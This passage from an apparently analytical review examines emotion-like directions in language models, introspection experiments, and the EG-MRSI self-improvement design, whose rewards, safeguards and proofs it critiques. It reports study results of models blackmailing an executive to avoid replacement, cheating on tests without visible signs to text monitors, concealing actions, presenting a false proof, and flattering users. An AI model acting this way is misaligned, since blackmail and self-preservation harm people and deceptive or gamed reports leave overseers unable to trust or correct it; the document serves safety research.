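| Cheating on the list-summing task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

In the blackmail test, the model manages a fictional company's email and learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the test too readily to blackmail anyone. They also steered the model on seven coding tasks that it could not pass without cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they steered most strongly against desperation to about 70% when they steered most strongly towards it.

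When the researchers strengthened desperation on the list-summing task, the model cheated without any visible sign of emotion in its writing, so someone who monitored only the text would have had no warning. Weakening calm produced just as much cheating, but also outbursts in capital letters.

The increases in blackmail in the table are stronger evidence than the decreases. Blackmail takes planning, so any steering that disrupts planning would also reduce it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, and strong "angry" steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. Disruption cannot easily explain a rise from 22% to 72%. However, these effects come from artificial steering, and the model's own fluctuations along the same direction might be too small to produce them.

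Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and rated each activity on the Elo scale used for chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would then win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering, or 15% after "hostile" steering. A pure modulator would not change such preferences, so these directions function in part as an emotional reward.

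Steering the model towards pleasant emotions does not make it safer overall. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more inclined to flatter users and go along with their delusions, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher. None of these results show that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave that question open.

### Evidence from other models

The blackmail result has not carried over clearly to another model. *Gemotions*, an online repository, documents an attempt to repeat the study on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 171,000 stories and the same 171 words. Pleasantness was again the main difference between emotions, at every layer examined, but the second axis separated spiteful emotions from serene ones and did not match intensity well. Steering had little effect on blackmail:

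| Steering of Gemma 4 31B | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Less "calm" | 91% |
| More "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| More "calm" | 82% |

The rates fall in the expected order, and the repository presents them as demonstrating causal influence. With only 100 trials per condition, however, chance could easily produce a gap of three or four points, and could plausibly produce even the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gemma also blackmailed so often without steering that there was little room for an increase. The replication supports the finding about how emotion concepts are arranged, but neither strengthens nor weakens the finding about conduct.

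Other work has tested steering on smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved the target emotion's activation in the expected direction in all nine models tested, the smallest of which was GPT-2 with 124 million weights. This is a much easier test than changing behaviour, since adding a direction to the activations should raise the measurement along that direction. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which way the text had been steered all agreed that its tone had shifted as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Researchers therefore need to check that steering has changed a model's state and not just made its output incoherent.

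### Emotions, concepts or situations

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the strongest current evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Finding a direction for "desperate" in a model, for example, does not establish that the model is desperate. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) make the same distinction in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. They do not require a body or conscious feeling, but they expect an emotion to involve both interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind works in response. Fear, for example, lasts for a while, narrowing attention and speeding up decisions.

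Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence for interpretation in Claude. They doubt that this amounts to emotion, partly because brain studies have found no consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, whereas Claude has a stable direction for each. But averaging over 1,200 stories would yield a stable direction even if the individual cases varied greatly, which weakens their argument.

Goldenberg and Gross's objection about reorganisation is more serious. Claude performs the same sequence of computations whichever emotion direction is active, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not show that its attention narrows or its decisions speed up. They found no modulators in Psi theory's sense. But Goldenberg and Gross also write that the representations do not shift motivation, which is hard to reconcile with the preference experiment, even if that experiment measured only stated preferences.

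Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the directions may represent situations rather than emotions. People use the language of desperation to describe having few options left, so a direction extracted from stories about desperate characters might represent "few options left". Sofroniew and colleagues' method cannot distinguish the emotion from the situation, because it recovers anything that correlates with an emotion word. On this view, steering works if and only if the emotion is a good proxy for the situation.

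Peiris relies mostly on evidence from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, desperation rose before reward hacking, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. But positive emotions increased destructive actions, such as overstepping limits while carrying out a task, and negative emotions reduced them. In one episode, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. Its desperation rose during honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these signals followed the model's progress towards having something to present, whether or not it was correct.

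Parts of this argument are less convincing. Peiris takes the steered Sonnet 4.5's composure while cheating as a sign that desperation was not the cause, but people also do desperate things calmly. Peiris later writes that desperation steering changed the style of the output but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of the published result. Even if the situational reading is right, the direction must have some causal effect, since adding it changed how often the model cheated.

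Anthropic's report includes episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic studied them with a different tool, which detects features such as "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion". Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in those episodes too. If the emotion directions don't change while the concealment features are active, a monitor that tracks only emotions will miss some of the most important behaviour.

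### Whether models notice their own states

Asking a model how it feels proves little, because it has learned from many human descriptions of feelings and can produce one regardless of its internal state. In 83% of Anthropic's interviews with Mythos Preview, the model volunteered that its self-reports might be unreliable because training had shaped them. Anthropic also saw a large jump across model generations in how positively models rated their own situation. The jump coincided with a change in how Anthropic trained the models' character, but Anthropic did not establish that the change caused it.

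A better test puts a known state in the model and checks whether the model reports it. In *concept injection*, researchers add a concept's direction to the activations, much as in steering, and ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought and what the thought is about. Trials without an injection give the false-alarm rate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, subtracts the false alarms from the correct identifications, so a model can't raise its score by always claiming to notice something.

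Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 recognised about 20% of injected concepts with almost no false alarms. Models that had not yet gone through *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised false alarms fairly often, and none scored above zero. Post-training seems to bring out the ability, but the kind matters. Some versions trained mainly to be helpful, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, also had high false-alarm rates.

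In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of about 32 billion weights and later asked the model about them. By default it denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of detection that faded in the last few layers. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

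Training helps even more. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, to teach models to detect steering. The models detected up to 95.5% of cases on concepts left out of the training. The experiments were set up differently, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Condition | Detected | False alarms |
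|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | As released | About 20% | About 0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Encouraging document | 39.9% | Up 0.6 points |
| Rivera and Africa's models | Fine-tuned to detect steering | Up to 95.5% | 0% |

A low false-alarm rate makes a model's report of a disturbance more credible, but the model can still miss many disturbances, so the absence of a report is little reassurance. Suppose the household robot runs on a language model, and something disturbs its internal state on one night in ten. If the model notices 20% of disturbances and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a disturbance on a night without a report is still about 8%, down from 10%.

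False alarms can also outnumber true ones when disturbances are rare, even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one check in a thousand involved a real disturbance, and the robot detected 40% of those with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 96% of its alarms would be false. An agent that rewrote itself at every alarm would mostly be responding to problems that didn't exist.

Identifying a disturbance is harder for a model than detecting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports evidence that the two abilities rely on separate mechanisms, and that models that detect a disturbance often give a made-up description of it. Even Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned models named only 71.2% of the concepts correctly. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with nine concepts, the encouraging document raised the information in the model's identifications from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, whereas perfect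 identification would give about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common. A robot with this weakness might detect a harmful change in its grasp planner but attribute it to its vision system and rewrite that instead.

An injected concept is also an artificial disturbance, and a model might be better or worse at reporting states that arise in normal use. Anthropic has some indirect evidence on this. It asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, then compared readings along the model's emotion directions with the emotion that another language model judged its answers to express. The correlation ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how pleasant the emotion was. Squaring these figures suggests that expressed emotion accounts for 3% to 21% of the variation in the internal readings.

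Some of the mismatch came from answers that described an emotion without displaying it. In one, Mythos Preview wrote of "something that functions like resistance". The judge rated the answer as showing very little distress, while activation along the depression-related directions was two standard deviations above average. The two measures may therefore have captured different things, so a disagreement between them does not prove the model was hiding anything.

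### Whether models know what they can do

A self-improving agent needs to know its abilities as well as its states. Its confidence is *calibrated* if things it considers 80% likely to succeed do succeed 80% of the time. If the robot reports 90% confidence before each of 100 grasps and 70 succeed, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To direct its learning, it also needs to be more confident about the grasps that will succeed than about the ones that will fail. A robot that succeeds with 80% of glasses overall could report 80% confidence for every glass and be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't use those reports to choose which glasses to practise with.

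Liu and van der Schaar found the evidence on such self-knowledge mixed. Language models can sort mathematical problems by the skills they require and can pick out training tasks that will help them improve. They also state falsehoods with confidence, misjudge whether they can do a task, and sometimes misidentify the tools available to them. On misjudging tasks, Liu and van der Schaar cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues. It found that models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but less well calibrated when predicting whether they could answer questions from an unfamiliar task.

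The weakness on unfamiliar tasks is more troubling here, because an agent that keeps improving itself will keep meeting unfamiliar tasks. Current models are also far ahead of those from 2022, so the size of the problem may be quite different today. People are also unreliable judges of their own learning. Liu and van der Schaar note that familiarity with material tends to make students overestimate how well they know it.

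### Who runs the learning loop

Liu and van der Schaar argue that lasting self-improvement needs agents that manage their own learning. They divide metacognition into knowledge, planning and evaluation, and argue that people do most of these jobs for most present agents. Designers choose the pool of tasks, the way the agent learns from its attempts and the measure of success, and the agent repeats the loop they set up.

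A fixed self-improvement loop can fail when the task changes. STaR depends on known correct answers, so it suits mathematics but offers little help to a robot learning to carry a full tray. A fixed loop can also fail when the agent changes, just as an expert learns nothing from a beginner's drills. Liu and van der Schaar cite research in which fixed loops became less effective as the agents' ability to solve problems outgrew their ability to check the solutions.

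They distinguish two levels of reflection to show what a more flexible agent would do. In Reflexion, a method for language-model agents, the agent comments on a failed attempt and then tries the same task again, which they consider ordinary learning. Reflection becomes metacognitive when the agent assesses how it learns, for instance by checking whether it gained more from retraining its weights or from saving notes. For the robot, "grip the bowl next time" is ordinary learning, while "practising at night with plastic glasses isn't helping" is metacognitive reflection.

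Liu and van der Schaar's main evidence that agents should do more of this themselves is Voyager, which did better in Minecraft when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts. This result is encouraging but narrow, and they acknowledge that the general hypothesis still needs systematic study. They also write that few if any agents revise how they learn. *Gödel Agent*, from 2024, was already a partial exception, and *Hyperagents* is a more recent one.

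Even so, they do not want agents to take over every job. An agent with complete control over its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people value, while an agent that needs constant human direction can improve only as fast as its supervisors can work. They therefore favour *shared metacognition*, which could take several forms:

- People and the agent could divide the jobs according to who does each one better.
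- People could set the goals and limits, and leave the agent to manage its learning within them.
- People could start with most of the control and hand it over as the agent proves itself.

Gradual handover is the most appealing of these, but it requires a way to tell when an agent has earned more control. Liu and van der Schaar suggest measuring how fast the agent improves, how quickly it learns an unseen task, or how well it performs each separate metacognitive job. The last is the most direct measure and the hardest to apply. To judge the robot's decision to practise with plastic glasses, an evaluator would need to know what would have happened if it had practised with mugs. The agent also keeps changing, so a test it passed may no longer be informative a few months later. Liu and van der Schaar would confine trial-and-error learning to sealed-off test environments until continuous monitoring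 is in place.

### Confidence as an input to self-modification

EG-MRSI takes the agent's own estimates as input through a metacognitive vector that records confidence, expected error and expected novelty. To build such an agent on a language model, an engineer would first have to choose a source for the confidence figure. The model could state it in words, a probe could read it from the activations, or a program could compute it from the agent's record of successes. The results from Mythos Preview suggest that what a model states and what a probe reads can differ considerably. Probes need particular caution because, as with the wrong proof, a signal like satisfaction can rise when the agent finishes something, whether or not the work is good.

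An agent's track record is the safest basis for self-assessment, but it describes the agent as it was before its latest change. If a robot rewrites its grasp planner, its count of broken glasses reflects only the old planner. The robot needs new trials to assess the new one, and an agent that modifies itself often may never complete enough of them.

Choosing among rewrites by confidence adds a further bias, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the robot considers 20 rewrites that make no difference, and its estimates of the improvement are typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The most promising one will then seem about 9 points better than the current version. If the robot adopts it and repeats the process, its confidence could keep rising without any real improvement.

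Using confidence as a reward would invite wireheading, even in an agent that cannot edit its own estimator. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them, and that this concealment could generalize to other kinds of secrecy. Rewarding high confidence might similarly teach an agent to report high confidence whether or not it has it. Rivera and Africa showed that fine-tuning can make models better at detecting their own states, but they knew which concept they had injected and could mark each answer right or wrong. A self-modifying agent in normal operation has no known correct answers against which to check reports of its internal states.

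Low confidence may also be a bad trigger for self-modification, because it tends to follow repeated failure. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed attempts activated the "desperate" direction, and strengthening that direction made the model more likely to cheat on tests. Anthropic also found that repeated failure was a main cause of negative emotional expression in Mythos Preview during training. An acceptance gate is a test too, so an agent that rewrites itself when its confidence is low might do so when it is most inclined to cheat. This inference combines results from separate experiments on two models. A direct test would compare how often the same agent cheats on its gate after repeated failures and after repeated successes.

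## The Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI architecture, step by step

In EG-MRSI, an agent's confidence raises its reward and so affects how strongly it rewrites itself. The design consists of one cycle that repeats at every step $t$. The agent has a *hidden state* $h_t$, a list of numbers representing its internal condition, from which it makes a prediction $\hat y_t$. It then observes the true outcome $y_t$ and does four things:

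1. It applies a mapping $\Lambda$ (lambda) that turns the state, the prediction and the outcome into the metacognitive vector $v$.
2. It computes an intrinsic reward from that vector, the emotion potential $f(v)$.
3. It computes the emotion gradient $\nabla f(v)$, the direction in which the reward rises fastest.
4. If the gradient is positive and the state holds enough predictive information, it applies an operator $M_\theta$ that rewrites the state.

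Ando writes the whole cycle in one line:

$$h_{t+1} = M_\theta\bigl(h_t,\ \Lambda(h_t, \hat y_t, y_t),\ \nabla f(v_t)\bigr)$$

Any non-empty input can start the process. Ando's example combines a boot message, a random seed of 42 and a prompt for the agent to describe its own configuration and propose an improvement.

### Three numbers about itself

The vector $v = (c, e, n)$ holds confidence, error and novelty. Suppose the household robot gives a wine glass a 70% chance of staying in its grip and a 30% chance of slipping. Ando allows the robot's confidence $c$ to be either the margin between the two, 0.4, or a value based on the entropy of the forecast, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The error $e$ is the absolute difference $|\hat y_t - y_t|$. Ando calls it a predicted error, although this formula gives the error the agent has just made.

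Novelty $n$ comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the objects on the table used to be 90% mugs and 10% wine glasses, and are now half of each, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Ando wants all three numbers to lie between 0 and 1, but this divergence has no upper limit, and the paper gives no formula for scaling it.

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* specifies such estimates more precisely. It defines confidence as the consistency of the agent's value estimates over a recent window, and uses running averages so that the agent does not overreact to noise. Ando requires only that $\Lambda$ be bounded and that a small change in the hidden state produce a proportionately small change in the vector, so one surprising outcome could still move the vector a long way.

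### The emotion potential

The reward is a double exponential of a weighted sum:

$$f(v) = \exp(\exp(w \cdot v)) - 1, \qquad w \cdot v = 1.2c - 0.8e + 0.6n$$

The agent starts at $v_0 = (0.5, 1, 0)$, with middling confidence, the largest possible error and no novelty. The weighted sum is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. Exponentiating twice gives 0.819 and then 2.27, and subtracting 1 leaves a reward of 1.27. With full confidence, no error and full novelty, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the reward is about 423.

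The agent adds this to its outside reward $R^{\text{ext}}$, which has a weight of 0.1:

$$\tilde R_t = f(v_t) + 0.1\,R^{\text{ext}}_t$$

An outside reward of 1 therefore adds 0.1 to the total whatever the agent's condition, and the last column of the table shows what share that is.

| Condition | $(c, e, n)$ | $f(v)$ | Share from an outside reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident and wrong | (0, 1, 0) | 0.57 | 15% |
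| Default start | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.27 | 7% |
| Accurate but unconfident | (0, 0, 0) | 1.72 | 5.5% |
| Confident but wrong | (1, 1, 0) | 3.45 | 2.8% |
| Confident and accurate | (1, 0, 0) | 26.7 | 0.4% |
| Confident and accurate, with full novelty | (1, 0, 1) | 423 | 0.02% |

A robot that is confident and wrong receives twice as much reward as one that is accurate and unsure. The formula for the potential does not compare confidence with results, although Ando describes it as favouring calibrated confidence. Error has a separate term, but higher confidence can outweigh it. If the robot's confidence rises by 0.2 while its error rises by 0.3, its reward stays the same.

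The double exponential also makes each gain worth more than the one before. At the default start, raising confidence by 0.05 adds 0.12 to the reward, slightly more than an outside reward of 1 would. Close to the best condition, raising it from 0.95 to 1 adds about 126. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger, each gain is instead worth less than the one before. EG-MRSI's basic reward has a maximum, because none of the three inputs can exceed 1, but no set point below it.

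### The gradient and the trigger

Differentiating the potential gives

$$\nabla f(v) = e^{w \cdot v}\, e^{e^{w \cdot v}}\; w$$

The gradient is $w$ multiplied by a positive number, so its length varies but it always points towards more confidence, less error and more novelty, in fixed proportions. At the default start the gradient is (2.23, −1.49, 1.11), and its length is 2.9, compared with about 4,000 in the best condition.

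Ando uses the gradient to modulate self-modification, so the emotion in EG-MRSI is both a reward and a modulator. A high value means a strong motivation to change. Perhaps unexpectedly, the robot's motivation to rewrite itself is strongest when it is confident and breaking nothing. It is weakest after an evening with no confidence and the largest possible error, when the gradient has a length of only 1.1. This design at least avoids the danger of an agent that rewrites itself mainly out of something like desperation.

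An actual rewrite requires two conditions:

$$\nabla f(v_t) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(h_t; y_t) > \Gamma$$

The condition on the gradient is ambiguous because the gradient is a list of three numbers, and the one for error is always negative. If all three must be positive, the agent never modifies itself, but if only the gradient's length must be positive, the condition always holds. Ando's proofs treat the gradient as a single number, which suggests length. In that case, whether a rewrite happens depends only on the information threshold.

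That threshold, which has a precursor in Ando's N2M-RSI model, applies to mutual information, which measures how much the agent's state reveals about the outcome. Suppose glasses slip half the time, so each outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the robot's state lets it predict slips and holds with 90% accuracy, the state contains 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. Ando gives no general default for $\Gamma$ but uses 0.1 in the paper's one experiment. If that value is in bits, 68% accuracy would be enough for the robot to start rewriting itself.

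The agent can't measure mutual information directly, so it computes a lower bound from its own forecasts:

$$I_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log Q(y \mid h) - \log p(y)\bigr]$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that the agent gave to the outcome that occurred, and $p$ is how common that outcome is in general. Overconfidence lowers this estimate. If the robot puts 99% on every forecast and is right 70% of the time, its state holds 0.12 bits, which is above the threshold, but the estimate is −1.0, so no rewrite follows. Unfounded confidence raises the emotion potential, but the trigger depends on whether forecasts come true.

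Ando adds a separate threshold for changes to the learning algorithm itself:

$$\Gamma_{\text{alg}} = \frac{\Gamma}{(1 + \epsilon_t)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the emotion gradient, again as a single number. With $\Gamma = 0.1$ and a gradient of 2.9, this comes to 0.0066. Ando describes it as a stronger condition, but the number is lower. An agent that has enough information for a small adjustment already has enough to restructure how it learns, and a stronger emotion lowers the bar further.

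### What the operator rewrites

The household robot illustrates Ando's four depths of self-change. A *parameter tweak* might alter how hard the gripper closes, and a *module rewrite* might replace the code that plans a grasp. A *learning-rule swap* would replace the method the robot uses to improve its grasp after breaking glasses. An *architecture rebirth* would rebuild the robot's entire reasoning system. Ando's examples of radical change include moving from symbolic computation to neural networks, or from probabilistic reasoning to logic.

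Ando's judgement that only this last depth is beyond current research has held up fairly well. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) lists agents that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that work in tests, as well as language models that write their own training data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

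The formal definition of $M_\theta$ is much more modest than these ambitions. The operator takes the current state, the metacognitive vector and the gradient, and returns a new state with the same number of entries. It can change the learning rule only if the state encodes that rule, and Ando does not explain how it would. The paper also gives no procedure for finding a good rewrite, which is the most important part of EG-MRSI, so an engineer who wanted to build the system would have to invent one.

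It is also unclear whether the operator can improve itself. *MetaRSI / RSI2* notes that the improvement operator in existing systems is almost always a fixed program, so "the loop improves the system but nothing ...". Ando's equations seem to have the same limit, because they include no rule for updating $\theta$, the operator's own settings. In the prose, however, Ando describes the agent rewriting its learning algorithm and its understanding of itself. To be recursive in the strict sense, EG-MRSI would need a hidden state that includes whatever controls the operator.

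The cycle has no acceptance gate, which is unusual for a self-improving system. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, 69% of 45 surveyed systems improve against a closed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Ando relies instead on a lemma that every rewrite with a positive gradient makes the agent more capable.

### Additions to the reward

Ando supplements the basic potential with six further terms. The table gives their formulas and the default values, where the paper has any.

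| Addition | Formula | Default values |
|---|---|---|
| Success memory | $S_{t+1} = \lambda S_t + R^{\text{ext}}_t$, as a fourth entry in $v$ | None |
| Event rewards | $+\,\xi_k$ for each event of type $k$; a penalty $\xi_-$ for misconduct | None |
| Delayed gratification | $+\,\xi_{\text{DG}}(z_t - z_{t-1})$, where $z_t = \lambda_{\text{DG}} z_{t-1} + f(v_t)$ | None |
| Baseline bonus | $+\,\xi_{\text{BL}}$ with probability $p_b$ | $\xi_{\text{BL}} = 0.3$, $p_b = 0.05$ |
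| Meaning density (MD) | $+\,\xi_{\text{MD}} \tanh(\text{MD}_t)$ | $\xi_{\text{MD}} = 0.7$ |
| Meaning-conversion efficiency (MCE) | $+\,\xi_{\text{MCE}} \tanh(\text{MCE}_t)$ | $\xi_{\text{MCE}} = 1.0$ |

*Success memory* is a fading total of past outside rewards. If the robot earns 1 at every step and keeps 90% of the total each time, the memory approaches 10. Ando says it strengthens the emotion potential, but $w$ has only three entries, so the memory has no weight. The weight would matter a great deal because the memory would enter the double exponential. With a weight of 0.1, a memory of 10 would raise the maximum reward from 423 to about 14 million. Outside reward would then count for far more than its official weight of 0.1 suggests.

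The agent earns *event rewards* for five things: getting a message across, repairing a misunderstanding, recognising its own error, discovering structure in meaning, and creating something with others. Spreading misinformation or hoarding brings a penalty. This is the only part of the reward that refers to other people, and the paper does not specify how the agent would detect any of these events. The bonus for recognising errors also gives the agent a reason to make them, since it can only recognise errors it has made.

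Ando intends *delayed gratification* to smooth out sparse spikes of reward and keep the agent motivated until results arrive, but the formula seems to make each spike bigger and follow it with a long series of small deductions. Suppose one success adds 10 to the reward at a single step, $\lambda_{\text{DG}}$ is 0.9 and $\xi_{\text{DG}}$ is 0.5. The running total $z$ jumps by 10, which brings an immediate bonus of 5. As $z$ decays, the agent loses 0.5 at the next step, 0.45 at the step after, and so on until the deductions have cancelled the bonus.

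The *baseline bonus* gives the agent 0.3 at random, on average once every 20 steps. That is three times what the agent gets for an outside reward of 1. Ando includes the bonus to keep the agent exploring early on, before it has found anything meaningful. But the agent gets the bonus whatever it does, so the bonus gives it no incentive to explore rather than sit still.

The remaining two terms are Ando's attempt to measure meaning. *Meaning density* divides the information that the state holds about the agent's predictions by the complexity of the state:

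$$\text{MD}_t = \frac{I(h_t; \hat y_t)}{K(h_t) + \varepsilon}$$

$K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the state, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. No program can compute $K$ in general, so Ando bounds it from above by the length of a compressed version of the state. A high density means the agent packs a lot of prediction into a simple state. The predictions don't have to be right, because the formula uses $\hat y$ rather than $y$.

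For a realistic agent, this term would be tiny. If the robot chooses among 1,000 possible predictions, its state can hold at most about 10 bits of information about them. Suppose the state compresses to 16,000 bits, which is small for a neural network. Its density is then at most 0.0006, and the bonus is about 0.0004.

*Meaning-conversion efficiency* is the gain in predictive information per bit of new sensory data:

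$$\text{MCE}_t = \frac{I_{t+1} - I_t}{\Delta S_t + \varepsilon}$$

where $I_t$ is the information that the state holds about the outcome at step $t$, and $\Delta S_t$ is the number of new bits from the sensors before the next step. This is a relative of learning progress, and like learning progress it gives nothing for watching static. Dividing by the amount of data makes a difference, though. If the robot gains 0.1 bits of predictive information from 1,000 new sensor bits, its efficiency is 0.0001. If it makes the same gain with its camera off, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, its efficiency is 10. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the robot would earn almost the full bonus of 1. The formula strongly favours learning from very little data, which might mean careful thought about old experience or might mean avoiding new experience.

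Ando connects these terms in a feedback loop. New data raises density and efficiency, which raise the reward and the gradient. These drive a rewrite, and the rewritten agent extracts more meaning from the next data. With the default weights, though, the two meaning terms can add at most 1.7 to a reward that confidence, accuracy and novelty can raise to 423.

### Goals the agent sets for itself

An EG-MRSI agent also generates its own goals. A second mapping, $\Lambda_{\text{goals}}$, takes the hidden state and the metacognitive vector and proposes a finite set of candidates. Ando assumes that each step has at least some fixed chance of producing a new one, so the agent never runs out. Each candidate goal $\tau$ must then pass two filters:

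$$g(h_t, \tau) \ge \gamma_{\text{goal}} > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad U(\tau) \ge 0$$

The score $g$ is how much the agent expects to improve at the goal by modifying itself now. The robot already handles plates almost perfectly, so "carry plates" would fail this filter, while "carry wine glasses" would pass. Because $g$ measures only expected improvement, a harmful goal such as "pick the neighbour's lock" would also pass if the robot expected to get better at it.

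The *external utility oracle*, $U$, is meant to reject that goal by rating each goal's benefit to society. An oracle here is a function that simply supplies the answer. A goal passes with a rating of 0, so it must be harmless but need not be useful. Ando does not specify who would build the oracle or how it would judge a goal that nobody has thought of before.

The agent never drops an accepted goal. It labels rejected goals as noise, stores them, and reconsiders them after every self-modification, since a better design may make them achievable. As written, the rule for promoting stored goals applies only the improvement filter, so the robot could later adopt lock-picking if the expected improvement became large enough, even though the oracle had rejected it. This may be an oversight in the text, and an engineer could easily apply both filters again. Even then, the agent would permanently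 keep any goal it accepted because the oracle made a mistake.

### The safety parts

The paper contains four components that Ando presents as safeguards:

- *Gradient clipping* caps the length of the emotion gradient at $K_{\max}$, the median length during a warm-up period plus three times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median).
- The *regulatory toll vector* $m_t$ is a list of running totals that start at 5% of their critical thresholds. Each step adds an amount between zero and a fixed maximum.
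- The *oversight classifier* estimates how often the agent violates policy. Its starting value is 0.02, or one violation in 50.
- The *ethics module* $\Phi_t$ evaluates proposed actions and structural changes by the agent's obligations to people, to other agents and to its own future selves.

Ando specifies only clipping in enough detail to work through an example. Suppose five warm-up gradients have lengths of 2.5, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3 and 4.1. The median is 3.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.3, so the cap is 3.9. Clipping would shrink a gradient of 4,000 to 3.9, and would also shrink an accurate but unconfident agent's gradient from 4.2 to 3.9. Since the gradient's direction never changes, every agent in that condition or a better one would get the same push to rewrite itself, and most of the emotional variation would be lost. Clipping does not reduce the reward, which can still reach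 423.

The toll vector's totals can only rise. If one total grew by 1% of its threshold at every step, it would reach the threshold after 95 steps. Ando does not say what the totals measure or what happens when one reaches its threshold. Ando also gives a starting value for the classifier's violation rate, but no equation that makes the agent respond to it.

The ethics module would come closest to an acceptance gate, because it is supposed to judge rewrites as well as actions. Ando describes it as a filter within the agent rather than an external override, and as a further source of intrinsic motivation. Ando deferred its inputs, training and formula to Part II.

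### One toy run and three missing parts

The paper's only experiment runs a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, for 150 steps. A graph shows the network's information gain rising past $\Gamma = 0.1$ at around step 18. The self-modification operator then switches on and stays on for the rest of the run.

This shows that a small network can cross a low threshold. Ando does not report what the operator changed or whether the network got better at anything afterwards. The run was not compared with one on a network that lacks the emotion potential, so it can't show that emotion contributed. It also doesn't test goal generation or any of the safeguards. The operator was active for about 130 steps in a row, so the threshold started the rewriting but did not make the network stop between rewrites and show that the last one had helped.

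*Emotion2Skill* (2026) offers better evidence that emotion-like signals can guide an agent's changes to itself. It uses emotion signals from inside a model to select and revise an agent's skills. Over three rounds of revision, the emotion-guided version pulled ahead of a version guided only by outcomes, and led by 1.6 percentage points in the third round. The gain is small and concerns skills rather than the learning rules and goals that Ando wants agents to rewrite.

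Ando announced EG-MRSI as a series of four papers. Part II was to cover the ethics module, value alignment and *rollback* (restoring an earlier version of the agent). Part III was to extend the design to groups of agents, and Part IV to deal with computing costs, physical limits and reproducibility. None of the three appears to have come out by early December 2026, about a year and a half after Part I. Parts II and III were also to explain formally how an agent would rewrite its own learning algorithm, so the design's safeguards and its account of self-modification both remain incomplete for now.

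## Whether the proofs of unbounded growth and bounded risk hold

Ando presents EG-MRSI as able to grow endlessly and to overwrite its own learning algorithm "under formally bounded risk". Both claims rest on proofs in two papers, the one on EG-MRSI and an earlier one on a simpler model, Noise-to-Meaning RSI (N2M-RSI). Most of these proofs fail, which a reader can confirm with simple arithmetic and a few counterexamples. Nobody appears to have published a correction or a detailed critique of either paper. Because of these errors, the theorems give no reason to expect either endless improvement or safety, though the errors don't show that an emotion-driven agent would stop improving or become dangerous.

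### A loop that feeds on its own output

N2M-RSI is a model of an agent whose outputs return as its inputs. Suppose the household robot keeps a diary. Each night it rereads the diary, writes a new entry with some randomness in the wording, and adds the entry to the rest. In Ando's notation,

$$C(t+1) = U\bigl(C(t),\ \Psi(N(t), C(t))\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the context (the diary), $N$ is random noise based on the agent's earlier outputs, $\Psi$ turns the noise and the context into a "meaning" (the new entry), and $U$ writes that meaning into the context.

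The main theorem is that the context grows forever once its size passes a threshold $\Gamma$. (In EG-MRSI, the same letter stands for an amount of predictive information.) The proof takes two things for granted. Each output $m$ enlarges the context by at least $\delta\,\Omega(m)$, where $\Omega(m)$ measures the information in the output and $\delta$ is a positive constant. And once the context has passed the threshold at some step $t_0$, every output contains at least $\Gamma$ of information. Adding up $k$ steps then gives

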